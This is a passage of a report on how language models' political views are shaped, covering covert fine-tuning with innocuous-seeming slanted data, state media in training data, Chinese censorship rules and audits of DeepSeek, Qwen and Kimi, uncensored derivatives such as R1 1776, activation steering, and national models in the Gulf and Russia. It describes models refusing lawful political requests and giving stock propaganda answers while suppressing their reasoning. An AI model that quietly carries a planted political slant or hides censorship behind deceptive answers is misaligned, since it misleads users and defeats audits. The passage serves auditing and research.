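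Chen and colleagues showed in 2024 that fine-tuning a model on openly political text also shifts its answers on other topics. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat tested whether the training text has to look political in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026). They prepared 200 questions about economics with right-leaning, left-leaning or balanced answers, all in dry academic prose that passed content moderation. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on each set, and another model scored the fine-tuned models' answers from 0 (right) to 1 (left).

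On ten subjects that the training examples did not cover, the right-leaning set moved GPT-4.1 an average of 0.19 to the right, and the left-leaning set moved it 0.17 to the left. The largest rightward shift was 0.32, on criminal justice. In a separate test that needed no judge, the model chose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning option. The left-tuned version chose the left-leaning option 84% of the time, and the right-tuned version chose it 23% of the time. Scores on a mathematics test stayed within one percentage point of the original model's, so a check of general ability would not have revealed the change.

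Smaller and more ordinary datasets had nearly the same effect. Sixty-two business and finance questions with slanted answers produced about three quarters of the shift. Fifty pieces of workplace guidance, written in the style of a human resources consultant, produced a leftward shift 90% as large as the left-leaning economics set did. A company could therefore change a model's politics by accident, and someone doing it deliberately could use a training file that a reviewer would find unobjectionable.

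Graham and colleagues also tried putting five of the training examples in the original model's system prompt instead of fine-tuning it. Right-leaning examples moved the model about as far right on economics as fine-tuning had (0.22 against 0.23), but they did little on other subjects and moved it left on criminal justice. Left-leaning examples worked almost as well as fine-tuning, with gaps of 0.10 or less. The evidence that fine-tuning spreads a slant much further than prompting therefore comes mainly from the right-leaning version.

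The effect was weaker in Gemma 3 12B, the open-weight model in the study. By the judge's scores, the right-leaning set moved it only 0.04 to the right, slightly less than the balanced set did, and the left-leaning set moved it 0.09 to the left. The shift was clearer when Gemma had to choose between two options. It picked the left-leaning one 39% of the time before training, 21% after the right-leaning set and 46% after the left-leaning set. In GPT-4.1, mixing in an equal amount of neutral data roughly halved the leftward shift, and the rightward shift remained significant on only two of the ten subjects.

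Sixteen Gemma training runs took about 1.3 hours on one high-end GPU, or roughly five minutes each. The 22 GPT-4.1 runs used 3.2 million tokens of training text. Evaluating the results took 199 million tokens, about 60 times as many.

### Continued training on a large body of text

A modifier can also train a model on ordinary documents instead of questions and answers. This resembles pre-training on a smaller scale, and the modifier shifts the model's politics by choosing which documents to include.

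In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) trained separate copies of two open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, on articles from Wikipedia and from Grokipedia, an encyclopaedia that Elon Musk's company xAI generates with AI. Both sets of articles covered the same 52,304 subjects. The researchers then measured how readily the models accepted a user's arguments over five turns of debate, with other language models playing the users.

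The design separated users' politics from the positions they defended. For example, a left-wing user might oppose a tax rise because it burdens workers, while a right-wing user might oppose it because it extends the power of the state. Across four models without the extra training, left-wing users were still 13.6 percentage points more likely than right-wing users to have their argument accepted.

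Qwen3-8B favoured left-wing users by 13.1 points after training on Wikipedia and right-wing users by 1.2 points after training on Grokipedia. For Qwen3-32B, the gap was 8.6 points in favour of left-wing users with Wikipedia and 0.1 with Grokipedia. The smaller model's 1.2-point gap is close to zero, though Elbouanani and colleagues describe it as a reversal. A questionnaire about the model's own opinions could miss this kind of change, because the change is in whose arguments the model accepts.

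### State media in training data

Training text can have a political effect that no developer or modifier intended. Waight, Yang and colleagues argue in *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, May 2026) that governments already influence models by controlling the press. Developers collect text from the open web, where state outlets often publish without a paywall.

To see how much of this text reaches training data, they collected 530,694 Chinese newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They then searched CulturaX, an open training dataset with about 189 million Chinese-language documents, for long overlaps with these articles. About 3.1 million documents (1.64%) matched, roughly 41 times the number from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned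 particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who excluded those sites would still include most of the matching documents.

The training data of commercial models is secret, so Waight and colleagues tested what the models had memorised. They supplied the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of the state-coordinated articles. GPT and Claude models completed 3% to almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, depending on the model. This was at least as often as they completed common phrases from the rest of CulturaX.

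Next, they added such text to the training of an open-weight model, Llama 2 13b, which had seen very little Chinese. One version was trained on scripted news, another on unscripted news from state-controlled media, matched by topic and date, and a third on general Chinese web text. All of them then got the same English training in answering questions. GPT-4o compared their answers to 144 questions about China, asked in Chinese, with those of a version that had skipped the Chinese text.

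After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the answer more favourable to the Chinese government almost 80% of the time. The other two sets of documents had a similar but weaker effect. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is, while the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democracy. The slant also appeared in languages that share written characters with simplified Chinese, most strongly in traditional Chinese and Japanese.

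Text tends to influence a model more when it comes late in training, and in this experiment the Chinese articles came after all of Llama's original pre-training. The experiment may therefore overstate the effect of the same articles when a developer mixes them into trillions of other words. It more closely matches retuning, where the modifier's text always comes last.

Commercial models show a pattern consistent with this influence. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's Chinese and English answers to the same questions without knowing which was which. On questions about China, they judged the Chinese answer more favourable to the country 75.3% of the time, compared with 52.8% for questions about other subjects. With a language model as judge, the figure for China ranged from 68.8% for Claude Sonnet to 88.2% for Claude Opus. Results were similar for questions from real users.

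Waight and colleagues then extended their study beyond China to 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its national language. They gave two GPT and two Claude models 4,941 prompts about these countries, in English and in the national language. The less press freedom a country had, the more favourable to its government the answers in its own language tended to be, compared with those in English. In the countries with the freest press, answers in the national language were about the same or slightly more critical. This is a correlation, and people may also write more warmly about their own country for reasons unrelated to state control. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, but the project's website has results from newer models for the memorisation test and two of the audits.

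Waight and colleagues call the influence so far indirect and unintentional. It isn't retuning, because nobody altered a finished model. Comparing Heron-Civic with its base model, Heron, would not reveal the influence, because any government phrases Heron learned in pre-training would also be in Heron-Civic.

The distinction is harder to draw when a modifier adds text in a language with few independent publishers. According to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, state media make up as much as 17.8% of web data in Uyghur. A foundation that trained Heron on all the Uyghur text it could find would pass on state messages without selecting them. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers filtered its Russian-language data for state propaganda. They argue that Russian law suppresses competing views on some topics, so the web overstates support for the official one. Their filter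 is also a political choice, but they have published it and given their reasons.

### The methods compared

A deployer can combine these methods, for example by adding a system prompt to a model that someone else has fine-tuned. The computing costs below come from experiments on models with 7 to 13 billion weights, and larger models cost more.

| Method | Access needed | Cost | Persistence | Visibility to outsiders |
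|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The model's input; possible with closed models | A few minutes of writing | Until the deployer edits it | Weights match the original; a user may extract the text |
| Retrieval list | The search software and its sources | Some engineering, no training | Until the list or the sources change | Cited sources, if the application shows them; exclusions are hard to notice |
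| Filter | The software around the model | A word list or a second model | Until the deployer switches it off | Identical refusals or error messages |
| Steering | Activations while the model writes | About five GPU-minutes to record activations, plus testing | While the host's software applies it | Only the answers; no hidden text and no change to the weights |
| Fine-tuning | The weights, or a developer's fine-tuning service | 50 to 200 examples and about five GPU-minutes | In every copy, until further training changes it | Weights differ from the base model's; the examples may stay private |
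| Continued training | The weights | Thousands of documents; one high-end GPU can be enough | In every copy, until further training changes it | Weights differ from the base model's; the text may stay private |

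## Chinese models and the versions others made from them

Chinese developers work under regulations that limit what a model may write about politics and a technical standard that sets a pass mark. Some of the resulting behaviour is in the weights, so people abroad who download a model get it too. Several companies have tried to train this behaviour out and have released the results as new models.

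### What Chinese rules require of answers

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires providers and users to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and bars content that incites subversion or separatism, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Providers that discover illegal content must stop it, correct the problem, for example by retraining the model, and report it to the authorities. Providers of services that could shape public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms.

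Article 2 limits the Measures to services offered to the public in mainland China, so a company that only published weights for download abroad would seem to fall outside them. But if a developer releases the same weights it uses in China, they include the effects of any training it did to comply.

A national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), sets tests for complying with the Measures. DeepSeek and Alibaba's cloud company helped draft it, and it took effect in November 2025. The standard lists 31 risks, eight of them violations of core socialist values, and at least 90% of a model's sampled answers must be free of all 31. This threshold applies to "original content that is directly output by the model", before any further processing, so a developer can't pass by filtering the answers instead of training the model to avoid these risks.

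The recommended test bank has at least 2,000 questions, with 50 or more for each of the eight political risks. Under the standard, a model must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously designed to elicit illegal content, and must answer all others. A separate bank of at least 500 questions that the model should answer must cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs". According to *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), by CEIAS, a research institute in Bratislava, a model may wrongly refuse no more than 5% of the harmless questions. This gives developers a reason to train a model to give the official answer rather than refuse.

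Showing that the rules caused the behaviour is harder. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time, and the other five at most 2.8%. The gap was much smaller on less sensitive topics. Some answers were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology. The Chinese model that refused least, ChatGLM, was also the only one released before the Measures took effect. This is consistent with regulation being responsible, but it is a single model, and Pan and Xu caution that their study does not establish a causal link.

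### What researchers found in DeepSeek-R1

*R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) showed that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that writes out intermediate steps before its answer, censors answers even when someone runs the downloaded weights privately. When a chatbot on a company's website refuses a question, the refusal may instead come from a filter.

The researchers took sensitive topics from 1,965 articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet. They collected questions on these topics from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o, and dropped any that at least one of three non-Chinese models flagged as unsafe. They then kept only the 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored. R1's censorship rate on this set is therefore 100% by construction and does not measure how often R1 censors in general.

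To measure how often R1 censors, they had GPT-4.1 write 30 new questions in each of 96 categories. R1 censored every question in 66 categories and over 90% of the questions in 86. The lowest rate was 67%, for the Great Leap Forward. All the categories came from censored material, so these figures describe how R1 handles topics that are taboo in China, not politics in general.

In the set of 10,030, only 2.7% of the censored answers were refusals. The other 97.3% were stock statements favourable to China. When asked for the historical context of Taiwan's independence movement, for example, R1 replied that Taiwan had belonged to China "since ancient times".

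R1 skipped its reasoning in both kinds of answer. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) calls this thought suppression and examines it in a smaller model, a 70-billion-weight Llama that DeepSeek trained on R1's output. In a balanced sample of 300 responses, 96% of the refusals had empty reasoning, but only 60% of the responses with empty reasoning were refusals. Others were brief, harmless answers or longer ones that followed the party line. When the researchers made the model skip its reasoning on 100 harmless questions, it refused three. Empty reasoning is therefore a useful warning sign of censorship but not proof of it, and seems to cause little censorship by itself.

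The reverse intervention had a much larger effect. When Naseh and colleagues started R1's reasoning for it, the model gave full answers to 97.9% of the 10,030 prompts, so it still had the information. It also summarised and translated sensitive articles without any sign of censorship. A newsroom that uses R1 only for translation might never notice the censorship in its other answers.

R1's censorship rate also varied by language. It censored 99.6% of the same prompts when they were translated into Chinese, 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi. DeepSeek-V3, the general-purpose model that DeepSeek used in training R1, censored 13.4% of the English originals.

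QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, clearly refused only 13 of the 10,030 prompts, and most of those 13 were about the Tiananmen Square crackdown. The researchers had selected the prompts because R1 censored them, and only about 270 of R1's censored answers were refusals, so the difference between the two models is real but smaller than it looks. The same QwQ model was much stricter on Alibaba's website, which suggests an extra filter there.

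### Newer models, and the trouble with testing them online

Most later audits queried the models through a company's service, so they measured the weights and any filters together. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara, 2025) used DeepSeek's API to ask R1, in Chinese, to comment on 646 censored topics. For 12 of them, the service blocked the request or returned a blank answer. For another 72, keywords from the question appeared in the reasoning but none appeared in the answer. This happened with none of the 20 comparison topics. A filter probably caused the blocked requests, but the keywords could be missing because of the model or because of something DeepSeek does to its output.

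The choice of host can change whether a model answers. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) found by accident that Kimi K2.6, when run on its developer Moonshot's own service, refused 20 questions about company reports but answered all 20 through another host. Eight of the refused questions concerned Kweichow Moutai, a state-owned company whose annual report quotes Xi Jinping, and six concerned Nintendo, whose report contains nothing political.

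R1 shows a similar gap. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' answers to 100 questions on sensitive Chinese topics. DeepSeek-R1's answers differed clearly from those of the mostly Western comparison models in all ten categories, while answers from the copy hosted by Amazon did not. The two copies gave nearly indistinguishable answers on sensitive American topics. One possible explanation is that Amazon's software always starts the model's reasoning, which was enough to undo most of the censorship in tests by Naseh and colleagues.

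An audit can sometimes partly separate the model's behavior from the service's filtering. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) measures how readily models help to spread political claims, and compares claims critical of China with harmless ones. Kimi K3's compliance was 64 percentage points lower on the China-critical claims. Moonshot's service blocked 55 of those 200 prompts, which can account for at most 27.5 points. The rest of the drop must come from the model or from a less visible filter. DeepSeek V4 Flash's compliance fell from 96% on the harmless claims to 18% on the China-critical ones. For ten of the 19 models tested, compliance dropped by less than 10 points, and Claude Opus 5 complied more often with the China-critical claims than with the harmless ones.

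In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied what makes models refuse requests. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the cities and the name of the government, so that the same request concerned China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse the Chinese version, which general caution would not explain. They were also less likely to help people organise than to help them express an opinion, even when the organisers supported the government. This matches earlier research on Chinese social media, which found that censors tolerated a good deal of criticism but removed posts that could bring people together.

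Liu and colleagues found weaker evidence in their broader comparison of Chinese and American models. The Chinese models seemed more inclined to refuse political requests in particular, by 18.4 points, but the difference could easily be chance and vanished when the researchers left out the two most permissive American models. They also counted blocks by the service as refusals, so they can't say how much of the pattern comes from the weights, though they did find the China effect among open-weight models.

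The effects can reach questions that have nothing to do with China. CEIAS asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about 36 countries and Taiwan. When asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi K2.5 soon began discussing the leadership of the Communist Party of China. The table covers the ten most affected topics, excluding Taiwan, and shows how often material about China replaced much or all of the answer.

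| Model | Asked in English | Asked in Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 | about 14% | about 14% |

CEIAS asked each question once per language and had Claude score the answers. It reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to various hosts, which may add their own instructions. The figures therefore show what an OpenRouter customer might see, and CEIAS says it is unclear whether local copies would answer the same way.

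Other researchers have found large differences between models' answers in English and Chinese. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026), GLM-Z1 gave detailed and accurate answers to all 32 sensitive questions in English. In Chinese, it refused questions about Tiananmen, censorship and Hong Kong, which an English-only test would have missed.

Not all current Chinese models keep to the official line. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) quotes GLM-5.3 Flash answering "Yes" when asked whether China violates human rights, and listing the documented areas. By contrast, when the German company Aleph Alpha tested models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot on 967 sensitive topics in September 2026, the models gave balanced answers in only 17% to 41% of cases, according to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026). Knowing that a model is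 Chinese is therefore not enough to predict reliably what it will say in a given language and through a given host.

### R1 1776

In early 2025 the American search company Perplexity published R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had trained further to remove Chinese censorship. The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* describes the procedure. Perplexity identified about 300 censored subjects and built a detector for questions about them in several languages. It used the detector to gather 40,000 user prompts that had triggered censored answers, and trained R1 on new answers to such questions. Perplexity said that finding accurate, well-reasoned answers was among the hardest parts, but it did not disclose exactly where they came from.

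In the model card for *R1 1776*, Perplexity states that the model "provides unbiased, accurate, and factual information". Perplexity tested it on more than 1,000 examples in several languages. Human annotators and language models judged how likely it was to evade a question or give an overly sanitised answer. Perplexity also reported that the model's scores in mathematics and reasoning matched those of the original.

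Naseh and colleagues, working independently of Perplexity, sent all 10,030 of their prompts to R1 1776 through Perplexity's API and found no censored answers from that service. They then compared its answers to 600 of the prompts with those of the original R1, after writing the start of the original's reasoning for it. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 judged the original more factually accurate in 58% of cases, and o3 did so in 62.5%. In one example, R1 1776 described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader at Tiananmen in 1989 and a co-author of the manifesto Charter 08, both of which GPT-4.1 judged false.

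These percentages measure how often two language-model judges preferred one answer to another, not how many errors either answer contained. They also compare R1 1776 with a version of R1 whose censorship had already been bypassed. Ordinary users of R1 would mostly have received the official line, so R1 1776 could still be the better source for them. But the result suggests that Perplexity's training added mistakes that the original R1 would not have made once it reasoned.

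Compressing R1 1776 brought back some of the censorship. Rager and colleagues tested a 70-billion-weight version at full precision and in a quantised copy, which stored each weight in 8 bits instead of 16. The quantised copy refused questions on ten groups of topics that the full-precision model would discuss. Asked about Tiananmen Square in 1989, it skipped its reasoning and declined with the same stock phrase as DeepSeek's models.

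Perplexity had the same fault in its own product. One of its engineers confirmed to the researchers that the company had evaluated the full-precision model but was serving a quantised one to API customers. Perplexity had fixed this by 8 April 2025. Naseh and colleagues published their clean result in May, so they may have tested the service after the fix.

A plausible explanation is that the extra training changed the weights only slightly and rounding them undid part of the change. Whatever the cause, a test of the developer's file does not cover the compressed copies that many people run. Perplexity's page on Hugging Face lists 12 quantised versions of the full-size R1 1776. The experiment used the smaller model, so it does not show whether any of these versions has the fault.

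Perplexity's tests support only a narrow claim of neutrality, that the model no longer avoids a set of subjects that China censors. The tests checked for evasion and sanitised answers, which correspond to refusal and omission. A model could pass while taking the American government's side on Taiwan in every answer, because the published description mentions no test for a slant in the other direction. Perplexity also chose the subjects, the replacement answers and the test questions. All the subjects concerned Chinese censorship, so the project did not address any slant R1 had on Gaza or gun control.

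Naseh and colleagues tried a broader comparison, using OpenAI's o3-mini-high as a reference, which they treated as relatively unbiased. GPT-4.1 rated the original R1's answers closer to the reference than R1 1776's answers in 70% of cases. This shows that R1 1776 had moved away from one American model's answers, but whether that made it less neutral depends on whether o3-mini-high is a good standard for neutrality.

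### Other edited versions, and steering

Two companies published edited versions of Alibaba's Qwen models in October 2026. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), an article from the anoni.net community, found no independent replication of the companies' results by 1 November. The figures are all the companies' own and come from the article's Chinese edition, *中國開放權重模型 Qwen 的審查與程式碼差距量測* (2026).

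Interpretic AI edited Qwen3.8-27B and tested it in Chinese with Pan and Xu's questions. A language model judged that the original censored its answers to 98 of the 113 politically sensitive questions, and that the edited version censored 4. Interpretic did not name the judging model, and described its method only as a "targeted weight edit", without a paper or code. The original's 87% rate is not directly comparable with the near-zero figure for QwQ-32B, because QwQ's test was in English and counted clear refusals.

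Hirundo edited Qwen3-Coder, a model for writing software, by training it to unlearn specific behaviours. On the company's own 500 questions, the share of answers judged censored, biased or propagandistic fell from 46.6% to 4.0%. Hirundo had also found that when the system prompt named an American defence contractor as the client, attackers could break into 70% of the applications the original model wrote, against 59% for a Chinese contractor. After the edit, this gap was no longer statistically significant. Hirundo had picked the programming task with the clearest gap out of 11. It says it can't tell whether anyone created the gap on purpose.

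Like Perplexity, both companies measured the success of a remedy they sell or promote. But Interpretic used other researchers' questions, which makes its result easier to check.

Steering can reduce political refusals without new training. In *Steering the CensorShip*, Cyberey and Evans (2025) found a direction in the activations of several open-weight models that runs from refusing to complying. In models trained on R1's output, they found a second direction, linked to skipping the reasoning step, and could remove censorship by steering against it. In *Refusal Steering* (2025), a steered version of the 80-billion-parameter Qwen3-Next answered political questions that it had refused before. The researchers considered its answer about young people's views of the Chinese political system balanced and not anti-Chinese. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) also reports internal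 features tied to Chinese government positions in DeepSeek and Qwen models.

However, Cyberey and Evans derived the first direction by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones, and steering against it made models comply with the harmful ones too. A host that does this to get answers about Tiananmen could also weaken refusals that almost everyone wants.

### What passes to derivatives

A derivative model can inherit a Chinese model's political behaviour in two ways. Its developer can start from the Chinese model's weights, or train another model on text the Chinese model generated, a method called distillation.

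DeepSeek itself distilled R1 into six smaller Qwen and Llama models, using about 800,000 examples. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites Naseh and colleagues for the claim that R1's censorship transfers to such models. Naseh and colleagues' figures hardly support this, since the six models censored between 0.15% and 0.30% of the 10,030 prompts. Yet Rager and colleagues found that one of the six, the 70-billion-parameter Llama, refused a range of sensitive Chinese topics. They were searching for refusals and asked for help with tasks as well as for information, which may explain part of the disagreement. To settle it, both teams would have to run the same questions on the same copy of the model.

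Naseh and colleagues also showed that a few training examples are enough to pass censorship on deliberately. They trained a small Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning examples and mixed in some of R1's answers about Taiwan. With ten of these answers, the model censored its replies to 82% of 200 new questions about Taiwan, and with 30 it censored 95.5%. With ten identical refusals instead, it censored 98.5%. Its scores in mathematics and science hardly fell, but the censorship spread to other Chinese topics. A company that distils a Chinese model for its mathematical skill could therefore copy the model's politics into its own from a few stray examples, though DeepSeek's own distillations suggest that this does not always happen.

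There is less direct evidence about derivatives of Chinese models. Liu and colleagues argue that restrictions in the weights persist in every copy and fine-tuned version, but they tested no derivatives. The quantised R1 1776 gives their claim some support, since the old refusals were evidently still recoverable after retraining on 40,000 prompts.

Singapore's national AI programme built one version of SEA-LION, its family of models for Southeast Asian languages, on Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and trained it further on regional text. Its origin in Qwen is a reason to test the model, but it is not evidence of what the model says. The closest measurements come from the research project SpeechMap, which found in May 2025 that Qwen3's open-weight models widely censored criticism of China. *中國開放權重模型 Qwen 的審查與程式碼差距量測* reports that they did so most thoroughly in Chinese, also in English, and only patchily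 in Finnish. These results can't predict how SEA-LION will answer a question about the South China Sea in Malay or Vietnamese, especially after more training in both. To find out, a tester would have to run SEA-LION and Qwen3-32B locally, at the same precision, and ask both the same questions in each language.

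## National, government and platform versions outside China

China publishes its requirements for models' political answers. Elsewhere, investigators mostly have to infer political aims from scattered evidence of very uneven quality. A deployer may announce what it wants from its model, but that does not show whether it succeeded. Outsiders may measure the model's answers, but can seldom tell from them whether anyone intended the behavior. A journalist may also report an aim citing an unnamed source, which readers cannot check.

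### The Emirati version of ChatGPT

*OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, Semafor, February 2026) reported that OpenAI was building a ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates with G42, an Abu Dhabi AI group. People familiar with the project said the new version would accommodate the local language, political outlook and restrictions on speech.

OpenAI officials told Semafor that they were designing the fine-tuned version for the UAE government to use. The claim about politics is much less well supported. It comes from one unnamed person who had worked on the project and who said the UAE hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's. This does not establish that OpenAI agreed or which subjects the political line would cover, and Albergotti wrote that the details were still being worked out. The UAE's hope is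 plausible because G42's chairman is the president's brother and the government's national security adviser, but his position is not evidence of what the model will output.

OpenAI planned to keep offering its global ChatGPT in the UAE and to tell users when local law restricted an answer. In *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), it promised that localising its consumer products would not change the substance or balance of facts, but the Emirati version was for officials.

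ChatGPT is closed, but an official with access to both versions could compare their answers to the same questions.

Albergotti argues that governments will find AI models harder to control than social media. Models are unpredictable, users can get around their restrictions with prompts, and people who dislike an official chatbot can run an open-weight model on a phone. Dissidents could also circulate fine-tuned models of their own. The argument is more convincing about the general public than about civil servants, whose employer chooses their software.

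Nine months later, on 2 November 2026, OpenAI signed four agreements in Abu Dhabi. Gulf News' *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (2026), a report from the state news agency, describes them. One covers the national oil company, and another investment analysis at Mubadala, the emirate's sovereign investor. A third provides for converting government rules into a form that AI systems can read, so that these systems can help officials check applications for permits and certificates. The fourth commits OpenAI and Inception42, a G42 subsidiary, to promoting AI in government, business and education for five years.

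Neither the report nor Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*, written for an outlet outside the Emirates, mentions a ChatGPT tuned to Emirati politics. The rule-checking system, already in use for food imports, is very different from a chatbot with a view on the monarchy, because each of its assessments can be traced to a particular rule and an official makes the final decision. A senior Abu Dhabi official told Essaid (2026), in *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times from days to minutes*, that the partnership began early in 2026. That fits the timing of Semafor's story but doesn't confirm the political part.

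### Saudi Arabia and the open Arabic models

The Saudi Data and AI Authority, a government agency, created a family of Arabic models called ALLaM. The Saudi company Humain took over ALLaM 34B and used it to build Humain Chat, a chatbot that *UI-Level Evaluation of ALLaM 34B* describes as a closed web service. A smaller ALLaM model, with 7 billion parameters, has open weights. Testing it would not reveal what Humain Chat says, because the chatbot uses a larger model and Humain may have added instructions or filters.

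Humain openly wants its technology to reflect local values. At the August 2025 launch, its chief executive said the company was proving that competitive technology could take root in "our language, our infrastructures and our values", L'Orient Today reported. That could mean many things, from dialect and religious etiquette to deference towards the royal family. Gizmodo, drawing on Bloomberg, suggested that the chatbot might comply with government censorship requests because a state agency had started the project. The suspicion is reasonable, but neither outlet showed that this had happened.

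A study by Meta's Oversight Board found that major chatbots, including Anthropic's Claude, refuse more often to criticise leaders of restrictive countries such as China and Saudi Arabia, according to a machine-written summary in the OECD's *AI Chatbots Amplify Government Censorship, Restricting Global Free Expression* (2026). If Humain Chat declined to mock the Saudi crown prince, a tester would therefore have to check whether an American chatbot also declined before concluding that Humain Chat's political defaults had been changed.

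*Jais 2* (2026), which covers an Emirati family of open-weight Arabic models, describes the developers' own test of whether their model responds without bias towards "both sides of politically sensitive content". The accompanying scores come from Arabic safety benchmarks and don't measure political balance. The 70-billion-weight Jais 2 averaged 88.7 on these benchmarks and the open ALLaM model averaged 80.8. ALLaM's average was lowered by a score of 45 on one of the five components, where every other model scored about 70 or more.

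### Russia's GigaChat

Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, has been unusually open about promoting its AI models for their political values. Its deputy chairman, Alexander Vedyakhin, told Reuters in June 2026 that the bank offered "sovereign models" to friendly states. He conceded that such a model would at first be slower and in some areas less clever than Anthropic's or DeepSeek's, "but it will correspond to traditional values". These remarks are taken from *Russia Says Its AI Lacks the Brains—but Excels at “Traditional Values”*, Kohanets's report on the interview for a Ukrainian outlet.

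Vedyakhin also said that Sberbank's partners can download its model GigaChat themselves but lack specialists who can train it not to produce content that their country considers undesirable. Sberbank wants to do that work for them. A hostile outlet carried the interview, but the quotations are good evidence of the offer because they come from a named executive describing his own company's business. He doesn't identify a customer or a finished model in them.

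GigaChat is now easier to examine. Sber presented two language models, GigaChat 4 and GigaChat 4 37B, on 26 November 2026, according to Vedomosti's *«Сбер» представил новые модели GigaChat и Kandinsky* (2026). The bank released GigaChat 4 under the MIT licence, and users may develop it further, according to ITWeb's press release *GigaChat 4, Kandinsky 6.5 and other AI initiatives* (2026). The political measurements so far are of earlier GigaChat models.

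In tests published in April 2025, Noels and colleagues found that the Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT refused most often when asked in Russian, and most often about people born in Russia. Both sometimes gave canned replies, which suggests there are filters around the model. Noels and colleagues think the companies may have tailored their fine-tuning or moderation to a domestic audience.

Some of this has innocent explanations. Noels and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal even when the model only said it didn't know the person. Google's Gemini, with its safety filters on, refused most about people from the United States and other developed countries, so caution about domestic figures is not unique to Russia. The concentration of refusals in the model's main language is harder to explain innocently, because Noels and colleagues did not clearly see it in models from other countries.

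A later check of GigaChat's open weights found much less. iva, a user of the forum LessWrong, asked a preview of GigaChat 3 with 702 billion parameters 21 questions that are sensitive in Russia, such as who started the war in Ukraine. The model refused two in English. In Russian, it refused three and gave pro-Russian answers to another three. Alibaba's Qwen3 gave answers favourable to the Communist Party to 19 of 21 questions that are sensitive in China, in both Chinese and English.

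iva called this a very quick check, and Claude both wrote the questions and analysed the answers. The two sets of questions also differed, so the gap between 3 and 19 is only a rough guide. Still, iva apparently ran GigaChat's weights independently of Sberbank's service. The canned refusals of 2025 may have come from a filter on that service, or the newer version may simply refuse less, and only a test of the same version both ways could tell.

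### An audit of Gemma and three derivatives

In its sales pitch, Sberbank assumes that a model adapted for a country will share that country's outlook. In June 2026, *Friend or Foe?* (Kamińska and Klynina, 2026) tested a similar assumption on four related open-weight models. The base model was the 12-billion-parameter version of Google DeepMind's Gemma 3. Its three derivatives were Lapa and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT's MamayLM, both for Ukrainian, and Saiga, for Russian.

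The study used ten narratives with which Russia justifies its war against Ukraine. These include the claims that Russians and Ukrainians are one people, that the United States organised the 2013–14 protests in Kyiv as a coup, that Ukraine has a Nazi regime, and that the atrocities in Bucha and Mariupol did not happen as reported. For each, the model had to divide 100% between the Russian narrative and the opposing position, which the study treats as factual.

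Every question came in English, Ukrainian and Russian, and in two formats. In the structured format, the model had to act as a neutral historian, list and rank the arguments for each side without balancing them artificially, and then give its percentages. In the conversational format, it had to write about three sentences on each position before giving the percentages. The models ran without a system prompt and always picked the most probable next token. Across four models, the questions, languages and formats made 240 combinations.

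The table shows the average share that each model gave to the factual position when it answered the structured prompts in Russian.

| Model | Adapted for | Factual position | Difference from Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | No particular country | 70% | |
| Lapa | Ukrainian | 50.5% | −19.5 points |
| MamayLM | Ukrainian | 77.5% | +7.5 points |
| Saiga | Russian | 78% | +8 points |

Lapa gave the Russian narrative a larger share than the factual position on six of the ten questions. It gave the factual position its lowest share, 30%, on the questions about the supposed coup and the supposed Nazi regime. Saiga gave the factual position 95% on the Nazi question, and that question alone accounts for nearly a quarter of the gap between the two models' averages.

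Both models gave much the same facts, including Ukraine's democratic credentials and the poor electoral results of its far right. But Saiga labelled the opposing arguments propaganda and discounted them, while Lapa presented them as legitimate historical counterarguments. A check for omissions would have missed this difference in framing.

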